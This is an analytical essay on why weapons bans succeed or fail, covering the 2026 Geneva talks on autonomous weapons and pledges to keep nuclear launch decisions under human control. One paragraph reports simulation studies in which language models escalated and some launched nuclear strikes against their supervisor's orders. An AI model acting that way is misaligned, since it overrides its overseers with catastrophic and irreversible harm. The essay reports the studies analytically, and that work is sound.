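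| Effectiveness | Against: pierced the best armour | For: had not decided the war | Against: reached well-guarded shipping | For: little gain over guns |
| Novelty | Unclear: old design, newly powerful | Unclear: recent, but akin to poison | Unclear: new vessel, familiar torpedoes | Unclear: new and untested |
| Deployment | Against: spreading fast | Against: major armies had it | Against: major navies had it | For: no army had fielded it |
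| Medical compatibility | Against: ordinary wounds | For: burned lungs and eyes | Does not apply | For: no cure |
| Disruptiveness | Against: commoners could kill knights | Against: could hamper stronger armies | Against: threatened British sea power | For: upset no existing order |
| Notoriety | Weakly for: the Church objected | For: memories of the war | For: strong public feeling | Weakly for: few people knew of it |
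| **What happened** | Armies ignored the ban | Most states complied | Navies broke the rules | States have complied |

The criteria fit the crossbow, the submarine and the laser well. Gas is less clear, with three entries in favour and two against. Effectiveness alone matches the outcome for all four weapons, so the other five criteria add little here to what Royse said.

This test is weaker than it looks, because Watts derived the criteria from the same history. The criteria also fit the earlier gas ban less well. They suggest that restraint should have been easier in 1899, when hardly any army had gas shells, than in 1925, when every major power had experience with gas. Yet the 1899 ban collapsed and the 1925 ban mostly held. States also ratified the 1936 submarine rules fairly widely, even though submarines were very effective and widely deployed. A government may sign a rule in peacetime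 that its navy will not follow in war, so a single score cannot predict both ratification and compliance.

### What else a ban needs

Scharre and Lamberth also consider military value the most important factor, but they weigh it against how horrible a weapon seems, and the balance determines whether states want a restriction. Whether the restriction can work depends on four further conditions: a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden, the practical ability to comply, a way to check that others are complying, and a small number of states whose cooperation is essential. Once a war has begun, states that keep complying do so mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind.

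These conditions help explain why restraint held for gas but not for bombing cities in the Second World War. Both sides had large stocks of gas and expected retaliation if they used it. Leaders could enforce a simple rule against gas by keeping the weapons in storage. A rule against bombing cities was much harder to follow, because aircraft were already attacking military targets nearby and often missed. Hitler initially held back from bombing British cities, but German aircraft hit central London by mistake, and Britain retaliated.

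Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu texts to the cluster munitions treaty of 2008, and classify only six as outright failures. These figures don't give a useful success rate, because the list includes bans on weapons on the moon and in Antarctica, where states gave up almost nothing, and omits most proposals that never got far. Comparing kinds of rule is more informative. Three entries regulate how militaries may use a weapon without banning it. The submarine rules and the 1980 landmine rules failed, and the 1980 rules on incendiary weapons had mixed results. Complete bans did better, including the one on landmines.

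Military usefulness may also explain part of this pattern. States probably choose partial rules for the weapons they most want to keep, and several of the heaviest users of landmines never joined the complete ban. Detailed limits worked better between the United States and the Soviet Union, where only two governments had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime. But their treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles later collapsed, which Scharre and Lamberth link to the rise of other military powers.

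### Useful to whom?

The same weapon can be vital to one state and irrelevant to another, but Royse treats usefulness as a property of the weapon. Japanese armies carried tens of thousands of guns into Korea in 1592. After the Tokugawa rulers unified the country in 1603, they faced no serious foreign enemy, and they let gun production shrink to at most a few hundred a year. This lasted for some 250 years. In 1523, Henry VIII restricted guns to the wealthy, but he dropped the restriction twenty years later when England went to war with France.

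A weapon's value to one state can increase support for a ban among its rivals. Britain complained in 1899 that other powers wanted to outlaw expanding bullets because Britain was the one using them, and it was probably right in part. The five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their nuclear weapons because they are so useful, and they want nobody else to have them for the same reason. Royse's claim therefore applies best to rules that would bind a weapon's most powerful users. Powerful states may want a possession restriction, a rule about who may have a technology, because the technology is useful.

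Governments are also often wrong about what a weapon can do. In 1899 many delegates thought submarines would be good only for coastal defence, but they still voted down a Russian proposal to ban them. Germany turned to gas in 1915 partly because it hoped to break the stalemate and feared that France would use it first. Hugh Trenchard, the head of Britain's air force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that the effect of bombing on morale was twenty times its material effect. A ban's fate therefore depends on how useful governments believe the weapon to be when they negotiate, and again when they fight.

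This makes Royse's claim more plausible but harder to test. A ban alone does not show that states thought little of a weapon, though Watts comes close to inferring this in suggesting that the bans on chemical and biological weapons may reflect their ineffectiveness. Gas had some military value because it forces an enemy to fight in masks and heavy clothing. In one experiment, soldiers made 17 to 23 percent more mental errors after seven hours in such clothing in the heat. Scharre and Lamberth point out that far more states would have used gas if military value were all that mattered.

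Stigma can make a weapon less useful. An army that expects never to use gas stops training with it, and a government that does use it may lose allies. A banned weapon's low military value may therefore be a result of the ban rather than its cause. The Second World War is weak evidence for this, however. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan, so neither regarded it as unthinkable. Japan used gas against China, which could not retaliate in kind. Fear of retaliation explains this pattern better than stigma.

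Expanding bullets are better evidence that a ban on a useful weapon can last. Police forces prefer them because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit someone else. Most armies don't use them, though they could buy them cheaply. Even the United States, which never joined the 1899 ban, uses them only in special cases such as hostage rescue. But an army loses little by giving them up, since ordinary bullets also disable people. For a weapon that could decide a war, the closest parallel is the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945, which nuclear-armed states have never agreed to make a binding rule.

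## Why there is no treaty on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Governments have discussed restricting such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2013. In October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations, but three weeks later a CCW review conference in Geneva agreed only to keep working on a text until 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. This is roughly what one would expect if Royse was right that states ban the weapons they can do without. However, some of the states that build or use these weapons said they would accept new rules, which fits that explanation less well.

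### Thirteen years of talks

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, called for a halt to work on autonomous weapons until states had agreed on rules. That November the CCW's members decided to hold an informal meeting of experts. In 2016 they set up a formal expert group, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019, but members did not agree to negotiate a treaty at a review conference in 2021.

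In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told its expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature." This wording let states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted voluntary guidelines work on the same draft. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half of the convention's 128.

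The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system." EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the report a significant breakthrough but says the description may be too broad, since a distant sensor might count as part of a weapon merely because it could feed data to one. States may have found such a broad description easier to accept because the report is not binding.

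Even this text was hard to agree on. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites two diplomatic sources who said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines because, it argued, the laws of war already govern these weapons. Russia, India and Turkey supported this view.

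### What the majority asked for

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. A protocol is a separate agreement under the CCW on one kind of weapon, like the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the proposal did not specify any prohibitions. A state could therefore have accepted it and still contested every clause of the protocol.

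Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then circulated a slower timetable, with fifteen days of talks in 2027 and fifteen in 2028. The Red Cross, which supported a treaty, wanted it to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict the others to targets that are military by nature (ICRC 2026). Halfway through the review conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

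### How one state can stop the CCW

The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal fails if any member objects. This includes decisions about procedure, which many other forums settle by majority vote, so one state can stop a meeting before anyone discusses its subject. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes two annual CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war in the week before the review conference. Russia would not accept the agendas unless observers spoke only at the end of the day. Its main target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United States objected to Russia's conditions, but both meetings ended without an agenda.

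The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so any member can block a text, but a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. Russia and the United States could have let the others write a treaty and then stayed out. Instead, they resisted even starting negotiations, which suggests they expected a treaty to harm them even if they didn't join, perhaps through condemnation or pressure on their allies and suppliers.

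### Who weakened the text

Schialer's proposal had clear majority support when the conference began on 16 November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording then changed. By Thursday evening all the main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon delegates considered a "framework protocol" that would largely specify and codify existing law. That night supporters of a treaty offered a plain protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol," then one with "binding and non-binding elements." At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions," and by 3:30 both were gone.

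News reports differ on who is to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names only Russia as blocking negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, adds that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate filibustering but thought the American delegates were seeking consensus.

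These reports are compatible if they describe different stages. The United States had voted against negotiations in October, and before the September report it had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its position. In Geneva it was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty and proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. By two o'clock on Saturday, the text no longer promised a binding treaty, so the Americans had obtained what mattered most to them and could look cooperative. Russia then deleted what was left. Both states therefore share responsibility for the loss of a treaty mandate.

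This reconstruction is least certain about the middle of the week, because delegates bargained behind closed doors and the successive drafts do not identify who demanded each change. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the American vote and stated preference for guidelines support Løvold's account. Israel's role is clearer. It opposed a timetable for binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), and it voted against negotiations in October. It did not need to use its own veto because Russia objected.

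The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument." This commits states to work on a text, with 2028 as the target, but not to prohibit anything, make the text binding, or adopt it. Any member can object while the group writes the text and again when a later meeting considers adopting it as a protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). After three years of work, states had made a small advance on the 2023 mandate, from writing elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself.

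### The votes in New York

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes better show how many governments want a treaty. The table covers votes in the First Committee, where every UN member votes on disarmament resolutions before they go to the full Assembly. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports the 2026 result.

| Year | Main request | For / against / abstaining | United States | Russia | Israel |
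|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General | 164 / 5 / 8 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 / 3 / 13 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2025 | Complete the draft elements, with a view to negotiations | 156 / 5 / 8 | Against | Against | Against |
| 2026 | Advance to negotiations | 163 / 5 / 9 | Against | Against | Against |

The United States was a leading developer of autonomous weapons in all four years, so that cannot explain why it changed sides. Between the 2024 and 2025 votes, the resolution came closer to demanding negotiations, and a new administration took office in Washington. A government can support a report on a subject and still oppose a treaty, so the early American votes were probably weaker support than they looked.

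The next table compares the 2026 vote with each state's involvement in the technology. "Not against" means the state voted in favour, abstained or did not vote.

| State | Involvement | Vote in 2026 | Position on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading developer | Against | Prefers guidelines |
| Russia | Major arms producer, using drones in Ukraine | Against | Refused negotiations |
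| Israel | Makes the Harpy, a drone that finds and attacks radars | Against | Opposed a timetable |
| China | Major drone producer | Not against | Open to a protocol |
| Ukraine | Builds and uses drones that can finish an attack after losing contact | Not against | Open to a protocol |
| Turkey | Makes the Kargu-2 attack drone | Not against | Prefers guidelines |

Belarus and North Korea cast the other two votes against. Neither is a leading developer of autonomous weapons, so their votes probably reflect their close ties to Russia more than any weapons of their own.

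### China's narrow definition

China has supported some form of ban since 2018, when it said it would back a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. A Chinese working paper that year listed five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, it operates without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions or targets, and it can learn to do things that its makers did not expect. In 2022 China used the same five features to separate "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which it thought states could keep as long as people remained in control.

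If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, it covers weapons that hardly any army would want. A drone that chose its own targets but accepted an order to return would be exempt. China could therefore support a treaty on these terms without giving up anything it was likely to build. The September 2026 description is much broader, because it depends mainly on whether the system can select and engage a target without its operator's intervention. China did not block that description, but it did not have to accept it as the scope of a prohibition. Until it does, its openness to a protocol shows little about what it would give up.

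### States at war

Ukraine's position is harder to explain by interests, because Ukraine and Russia have similar military reasons to want autonomy but took opposite positions in Geneva. Both sides in their war jam the radio links between drones and pilots, which gives them a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone. In most of the known systems a pilot still picks the target, so they are not fully autonomous, but the jamming encourages both sides to leave more of the decision to software.

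Ukraine depends on European governments that mostly favour new rules, and it may have had diplomatic reasons to agree with them. It could also expect Russia to block any treaty, so agreeing was unlikely to commit it to anything. Iran, which the United States and Israel have attacked with the help of AI targeting systems, also said it was willing to consider a protocol. Iran had more to gain than Ukraine from limits on its enemies' technology, though it too could expect Russia to object.

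France and Germany's position is unclear. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting, they joined about 50 states in October in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, but in November they were among the countries resisting a binding law. They may have wanted formal negotiations that ended in a non-binding text, or their position may have softened as the conference approached.

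### How much harm there is

The argument for a ban would be stronger if anyone knew how many people autonomous weapons had killed. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used drones, or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, to hunt down retreating fighters in 2020. The report did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own targets in that attack or that it had killed anyone, though it is often cited as the first known case of an autonomous weapon attacking people.

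Even supporters of a treaty disagree about how common autonomous attacks are. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, said in Geneva that "Slaughterbots are already here." Other activists told the Associated Press that armies had used drones capable of independent strikes in a few cases but had not deployed them widely. Reported numbers are much higher for AI-assisted targeting, in which systems mostly suggest targets for people to approve. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Guardian reported tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran that used such systems, with mass casualties, but gave no source for the figure. These deaths are relevant to military AI in general, but they count as deaths from autonomous weapons only if the human approval was a formality.

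Reliable figures would be hard to collect even if armies cooperated more. A strike leaves much the same wreckage whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and many drones can operate either way. The best evidence is usually in the weapon's records, which the army that fired it controls, and civilian victims seldom have any way to find out how the target was chosen.

Some researchers and governments argue that autonomy could reduce civilian deaths. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that a robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself and does not act from fear or revenge. The United States told the CCW in 2018 that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate. The argument is plausible, since frightened and exhausted soldiers do kill civilians by mistake. But testing it would require comparing human and machine decisions under similar conditions in war,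 and no army appears to have published such a comparison.

Even with a lower error rate, autonomous weapons could kill more civilians if they made attacks more frequent. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes and hit civilians in 10 of them. If software halves the error rate to 5 percent but allows 400 strikes in the same period, 20 will hit civilians. The army could truthfully describe each strike as safer even though civilian deaths had doubled.

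This uncertainty also limits what the failure in Geneva can show about norms. Autonomous weapons have had few confirmed victims so far, so the harm explanation and the interest explanation both predict a weak norm. The harm explanation does not easily account for the support of 163 states, unless it includes expected harm.

### Norms that armies make by themselves

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss think people seeking a treaty overlook where norms are already forming. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), they criticise accounts like Finnemore and Sikkink's for concentrating on publicly debated norms. They distinguish fundamental norms, such as the duty to spare civilians, from procedural norms, which are standards for how to carry out a task. Engineers and soldiers can create procedural norms by designing, testing and using a weapon in a particular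 way, without anyone proposing a rule. Once enough armies do the same thing, it starts to seem normal, and then appropriate.

Their later book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), applies this to air defence. Navies and armies have been automating parts of air defence for decades because missiles arrive too quickly for people to do all the work. In many of these systems the operator supervises a computer and has seconds to intervene. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in the Gulf misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Human operators were present but relied on the computer's classification. Bode and Huelss argue that such practices have made very limited human control seem acceptable before diplomats have agreed on how much control the law should require.

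Delay may favour the states that build the weapons, even if they persuade no one at the talks, because each year of use gives them more practice to cite when negotiators define adequate control. Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the CCW's protocols, finding that early, narrow bans worked better than restrictions on weapons that armies already relied on. It adds that targeting software would be harder to remove than landmines, because it leaves nothing in the ground to clear and spreads through military doctrine and supply chains.

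The theory can explain how a standard becomes familiar better than it can explain how it becomes binding on others. An army may use a weapon routinely without believing that anyone ought to, and Jurkovich would not call that a norm. Landmines were standard equipment for decades before most states banned them. Practice may therefore give producers an advantage in later negotiations without settling the outcome. Bode and Huelss's argument would be stronger if governments began to condemn others for departing from the standards their own armies had created.

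### Whether interests explain the failure

National interests explain the absence of a treaty well. The states that did most to prevent one included two major arms producers, and they preferred guidelines or open-ended discussion that would not restrict their programmes. But a country's weapons are a less reliable guide to its position, as China, Ukraine, Belarus and the change in the American vote show. Governments also considered their alliances, their reputations and what they expected other governments to do.

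The voting rule mattered too. The interests of Russia and the United States prevailed so completely because the talks took place in a forum where a single objection was enough to block negotiations. Under majority voting, the two countries would have lost the vote on whether to negotiate. They would probably have stayed outside the resulting treaty, but they could not have stopped others from writing one.

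A veto also allows other governments to support a treaty without expecting to be bound by it. Negotiations outside the CCW would remove this protection. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and other states to prepare such a process, with the landmine treaty as one model. If China, France, Germany or Ukraine took part and accepted limits on weapons they were building, that would be much better evidence of their intentions than anything they did in Geneva.

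A treaty without the main producers could still settle a definition and prohibit its members from buying, hosting or helping to build the forbidden weapons. The prohibition would matter most if the treaty included countries that supply components or fight alongside the United States. Members could also cite an agreed rule when condemning an attack, which is difficult while states dispute what human control means. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said in Geneva that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

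The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons shows how limited the effect of a treaty on autonomous weapons might be. A majority in the General Assembly launched the negotiations, and states finished the text within months, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Autonomous weapons are easier to build than nuclear weapons, so more countries will be able to choose whether to have them, and a treaty could influence that choice. Such a treaty would also be harder to police. An inspector can count missiles or watch an army destroy its mines, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval today may stop needing it after a software update.

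## Nuclear launch decisions and voluntary rules for military AI

Neither the United States nor China has accepted limits on autonomous weapons that it is likely to build. Yet in November 2024 their leaders agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Powerful states have also written or endorsed several voluntary codes for military AI. Nobody outvoted or shamed these states into accepting the rules, so the rules are good evidence of what powerful states will promise by choice.

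### The Biden–Xi statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it the first such statement by the two countries. The statement is one sentence in a meeting summary. The leaders signed nothing, did not define human control and set up no way to check it.

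The United States had already committed, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keeping a human "in the loop", and Britain and France made a similar pledge that year. The British and French wording covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision, so it extends to the information that reaches a leader, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself.

A promise to keep nuclear launches under human control is easier for some states to make than for others. A president whose submarines would survive a surprise attack can wait for confirmation and gains little from automatic launch. A government that could lose its leaders and communications in the first minutes of a war has more reason to want automatic launch. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, though it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. A North Korean law of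 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system, though this may mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine. Human control therefore best suits states with secure arsenals, much as the norm against assassination suited states with large armies.

### False warnings

A machine that launched nuclear weapons by mistake could kill more people than any weapon that states have banned. But the Lima promise prevents little if no government meant to build one. The more likely danger is that software will mislead the person who makes the decision. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. If a more trusting officer had passed the warning on and a leader had believed it, the leader could have ordered a nuclear strike with people in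 control throughout.

RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* gives several reasons why AI could make such errors more likely. Developers have little real data on nuclear attacks for training a warning system, and an enemy could corrupt what they have. Fast output leaves less time for deliberation, and operators under pressure may see a machine's recommendation as more objective than a colleague's. However, Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) points out that better processing could reduce false alarms. It also reproduces a comparison by researcher Alice Saltini, in which American, Chinese and Russian sources all discuss AI for early warning, command decisions and targeting. The Lima statement restricts none of these uses.

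*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models played national decision-makers. All five models in a 2024 study tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Developers have since replaced these models, and behaviour in a simulated crisis may not predict behaviour in a real one. The results support keeping launch authority away from machines, but they don't show how well a leader would handle a machine's advice.

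### The nuclear states vote no

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further, adopting the non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, member states demanded human control and oversight over the whole of nuclear command, control and communications. They also urged nuclear states to publish doctrines confirming that these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons.

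The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

RSIS summarises their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the resolution covered too narrow a range of risks and took too little account of differences in how nuclear states run their systems and what they disclose.

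The objection about benefits has some basis, since the resolution mentions possible benefits of AI for verifying disarmament but none for warning or command. However, Britain and France had already promised human control over everything critical to informing a launch decision, which is close to what the Assembly demanded. They were probably less worried about the principle than about publishing how they apply it and letting states without nuclear weapons write rules for those that have them. Russia's complaint was openly about who should discuss the matter first.

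The Assembly adopted a wider resolution on military AI the same day, by 167 votes to 5. It mainly arranged three days of informal discussions in Geneva, and Britain, France and China neither opposed it nor abstained. The United States voted against it after supporting a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of "creating a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The discussions themselves were unlikely to create such a regime, so the United States was objecting to what they might lead to.

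### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States had been more willing to write rules itself. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states, most of them American allies and partners, had endorsed it by late 2024, but China, Russia and India had not. Endorsing states agree to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, train the people who use it, test it, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The February version also contained the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, one of the few provisions whose breach would have been unmistakable, but the final version of November 2023 left it out.

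The Netherlands and South Korea meanwhile started a series of summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" at The Hague in 2023. The organisers did not invite Russia, and Israel attended without endorsing the text. In Seoul in 2024, about as many states endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present accepted a list of 20 principles. Britain, France and Germany were among them, but the United States and China declined.

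Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the problem at A Coruña as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government fears restraining itself while its rivals do not. The principles did little to restrain governments, however, which weakens this explanation. They covered areas such as human responsibility, risk assessment and training, and states were to share information only where national security allowed.

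The table compares what each text would require.

| Text | Main request | Military powers outside it | What a participant gives up | Harm it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | All except the United States and China | Fully automatic launch | A launch by malfunction |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Human control over all of nuclear command, and published doctrines | All nine nuclear-armed states opposed it or abstained | Some secrecy and perhaps some automation | Automatic launch and some false warnings |
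| Political Declaration, 2023 | Legal review, oversight, testing, training and a means of switching off | China, Russia, India | Little, if its army already has such rules | Accidents with poorly tested systems |
| The Hague, 2023 | Responsible use and further discussion | Russia, Israel | Nothing specific | None directly |
| Seoul, 2024 | Lawful use, risk assessment and human control, including over nuclear weapons | China, Russia | Little beyond automatic launch | Accidents and automatic launch |
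| A Coruña, 2026 | Human responsibility, clear command, testing and training | United States, China, Russia | Little that is specific | Accidents with poorly tested systems |

Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, report that the main criticism of the Political Declaration and the Hague text is that neither defines "responsible AI". Under Jurkovich's test, a norm must specify an act, and much of the content of both documents is too vague to qualify. Some of it could still be useful. An army that had never tested its targeting software for errors might start doing so because its government endorsed the declaration, and better testing could save civilians even if nobody has defined "responsible".

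### Nobody can check

None of these texts provides for inspections. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, but their methods don't yet give conclusive answers that all experts would accept.

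Violations of AI rules are especially hard to detect in nuclear command. States keep these systems secret partly because an enemy who understood them could disable them. Even an inspector who confirmed that a person held the required position could not tell whether that person would question the computer's output.

Sweijs and Romansky are more hopeful. They mention a project in which Britain and Norway rehearsed verifying the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon, and suggest combining technical checks with measures that build trust. States could explain their doctrines to one another or describe how they test their systems. This would reduce misunderstanding between governments that want to comply, but it would do little to catch one that was lying.

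### The US–China talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. After their September summit in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also created a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence". It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

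The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same week that the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended without a mandate for a treaty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that Bessent did not expect competition over AI to affect the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

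As Bessent described it, the understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons but sets a weaker standard. The leaders spoke of human control in Lima, whereas a person can be "involved" just by approving a list of targets that software has drawn up. It is also unclear how much the word "major" exempts. One drone choosing one target is hardly a major military operation, so both countries could honour the agreement and still build the weapons under discussion in Geneva.

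Trump and Xi also held a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin that day. The meeting produced general language on nuclear risks but no specific steps, according to EconoTimes' *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026). New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, had expired in February.

### Do states promise only what they already intend?

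If they do, their pledges should match their existing policies, and no one should have to cancel anything. Both predictions seem to hold. The American defence department had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, weeks before the United States presented similar rules to the world. Britain and France call their nuclear pledge "long-standing policy". No government appears to have abandoned a weapon or a command system because of any of these texts. By contrast, the United States cancelled a blinding laser programme in 1995.

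But if intentions explained which promises states sign, states would also be quick to sign those they already mean to keep, and often they have not been. By May 2024, American officials were publicly urging China and Russia to match the nuclear pledge. China did not do so until November, and Russia was not among the states that the General Assembly credited with a pledge in 2025. Both may have been withholding an easy concession in the hope of getting something in return, or they may have wanted to keep their options open. The American refusal at A Coruña is harder to explain by intentions, since the principles resembled those that the United States had promoted three years earlier.

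Intention therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. A government also considers who wrote a rule and who could later invoke it. The Trump administration rejected the General Assembly's resolutions and the A Coruña principles, then accepted human involvement in a private understanding with its main rival. A pledge between two leaders creates no committee, no annual vote and no role for the other 191 members of the United Nations. This self-interest is narrower than the kind Royse had in mind, because it concerns control over the rule more than the usefulness of the weapon.

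### Why cheap promises may still matter

Two governments can gain from promising each other to do what both already intended. Suppose each has left launch decisions to people but suspects the other of automating them. In a crisis, each might fear that a failed sensor on the other side could start a war, and might automate its own response or prepare to strike first. A mutual pledge that both believed would remove this reason for doing so, but such a pledge is hard to trust because neither can look inside the other's system. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes bold joint action very difficult.

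Voluntary promises can also develop into stronger commitments. A little over a year after Lima, the UN General Assembly cited the Lima sentence and urged "other similar explicit declarations". The US Congress wrote a related principle into a defence act in December 2024 as a statement of policy, but members had proposed a law on the subject in 2023, so the idea did not come from Lima. Older weapons rules have a mixed record. The ban on exploding bullets led to another ban, but the submarine rules broke down in war.

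The best evidence that human control over nuclear launches is becoming a lasting norm is that American support for it survived a change of president. Trump reversed American votes on military AI at the United Nations, yet his administration presented an agreement on human involvement as one of the main achievements of his trip to Asia. Support for the REAIM texts fell over the same period, so the principle seems to be lasting better than the forums that promote it. Keeping to it has not yet required much sacrifice from anyone, but that could change if faster missiles shorten the time for a decision, or if warning software becomes so accurate that a leader who hesitates looks reckless. Britain and France would then face a harder choice than China, because they have promised to keep people in control of the information behind a decision as well as the decision itself.

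## Campaigners, small states and companies as norm entrepreneurs

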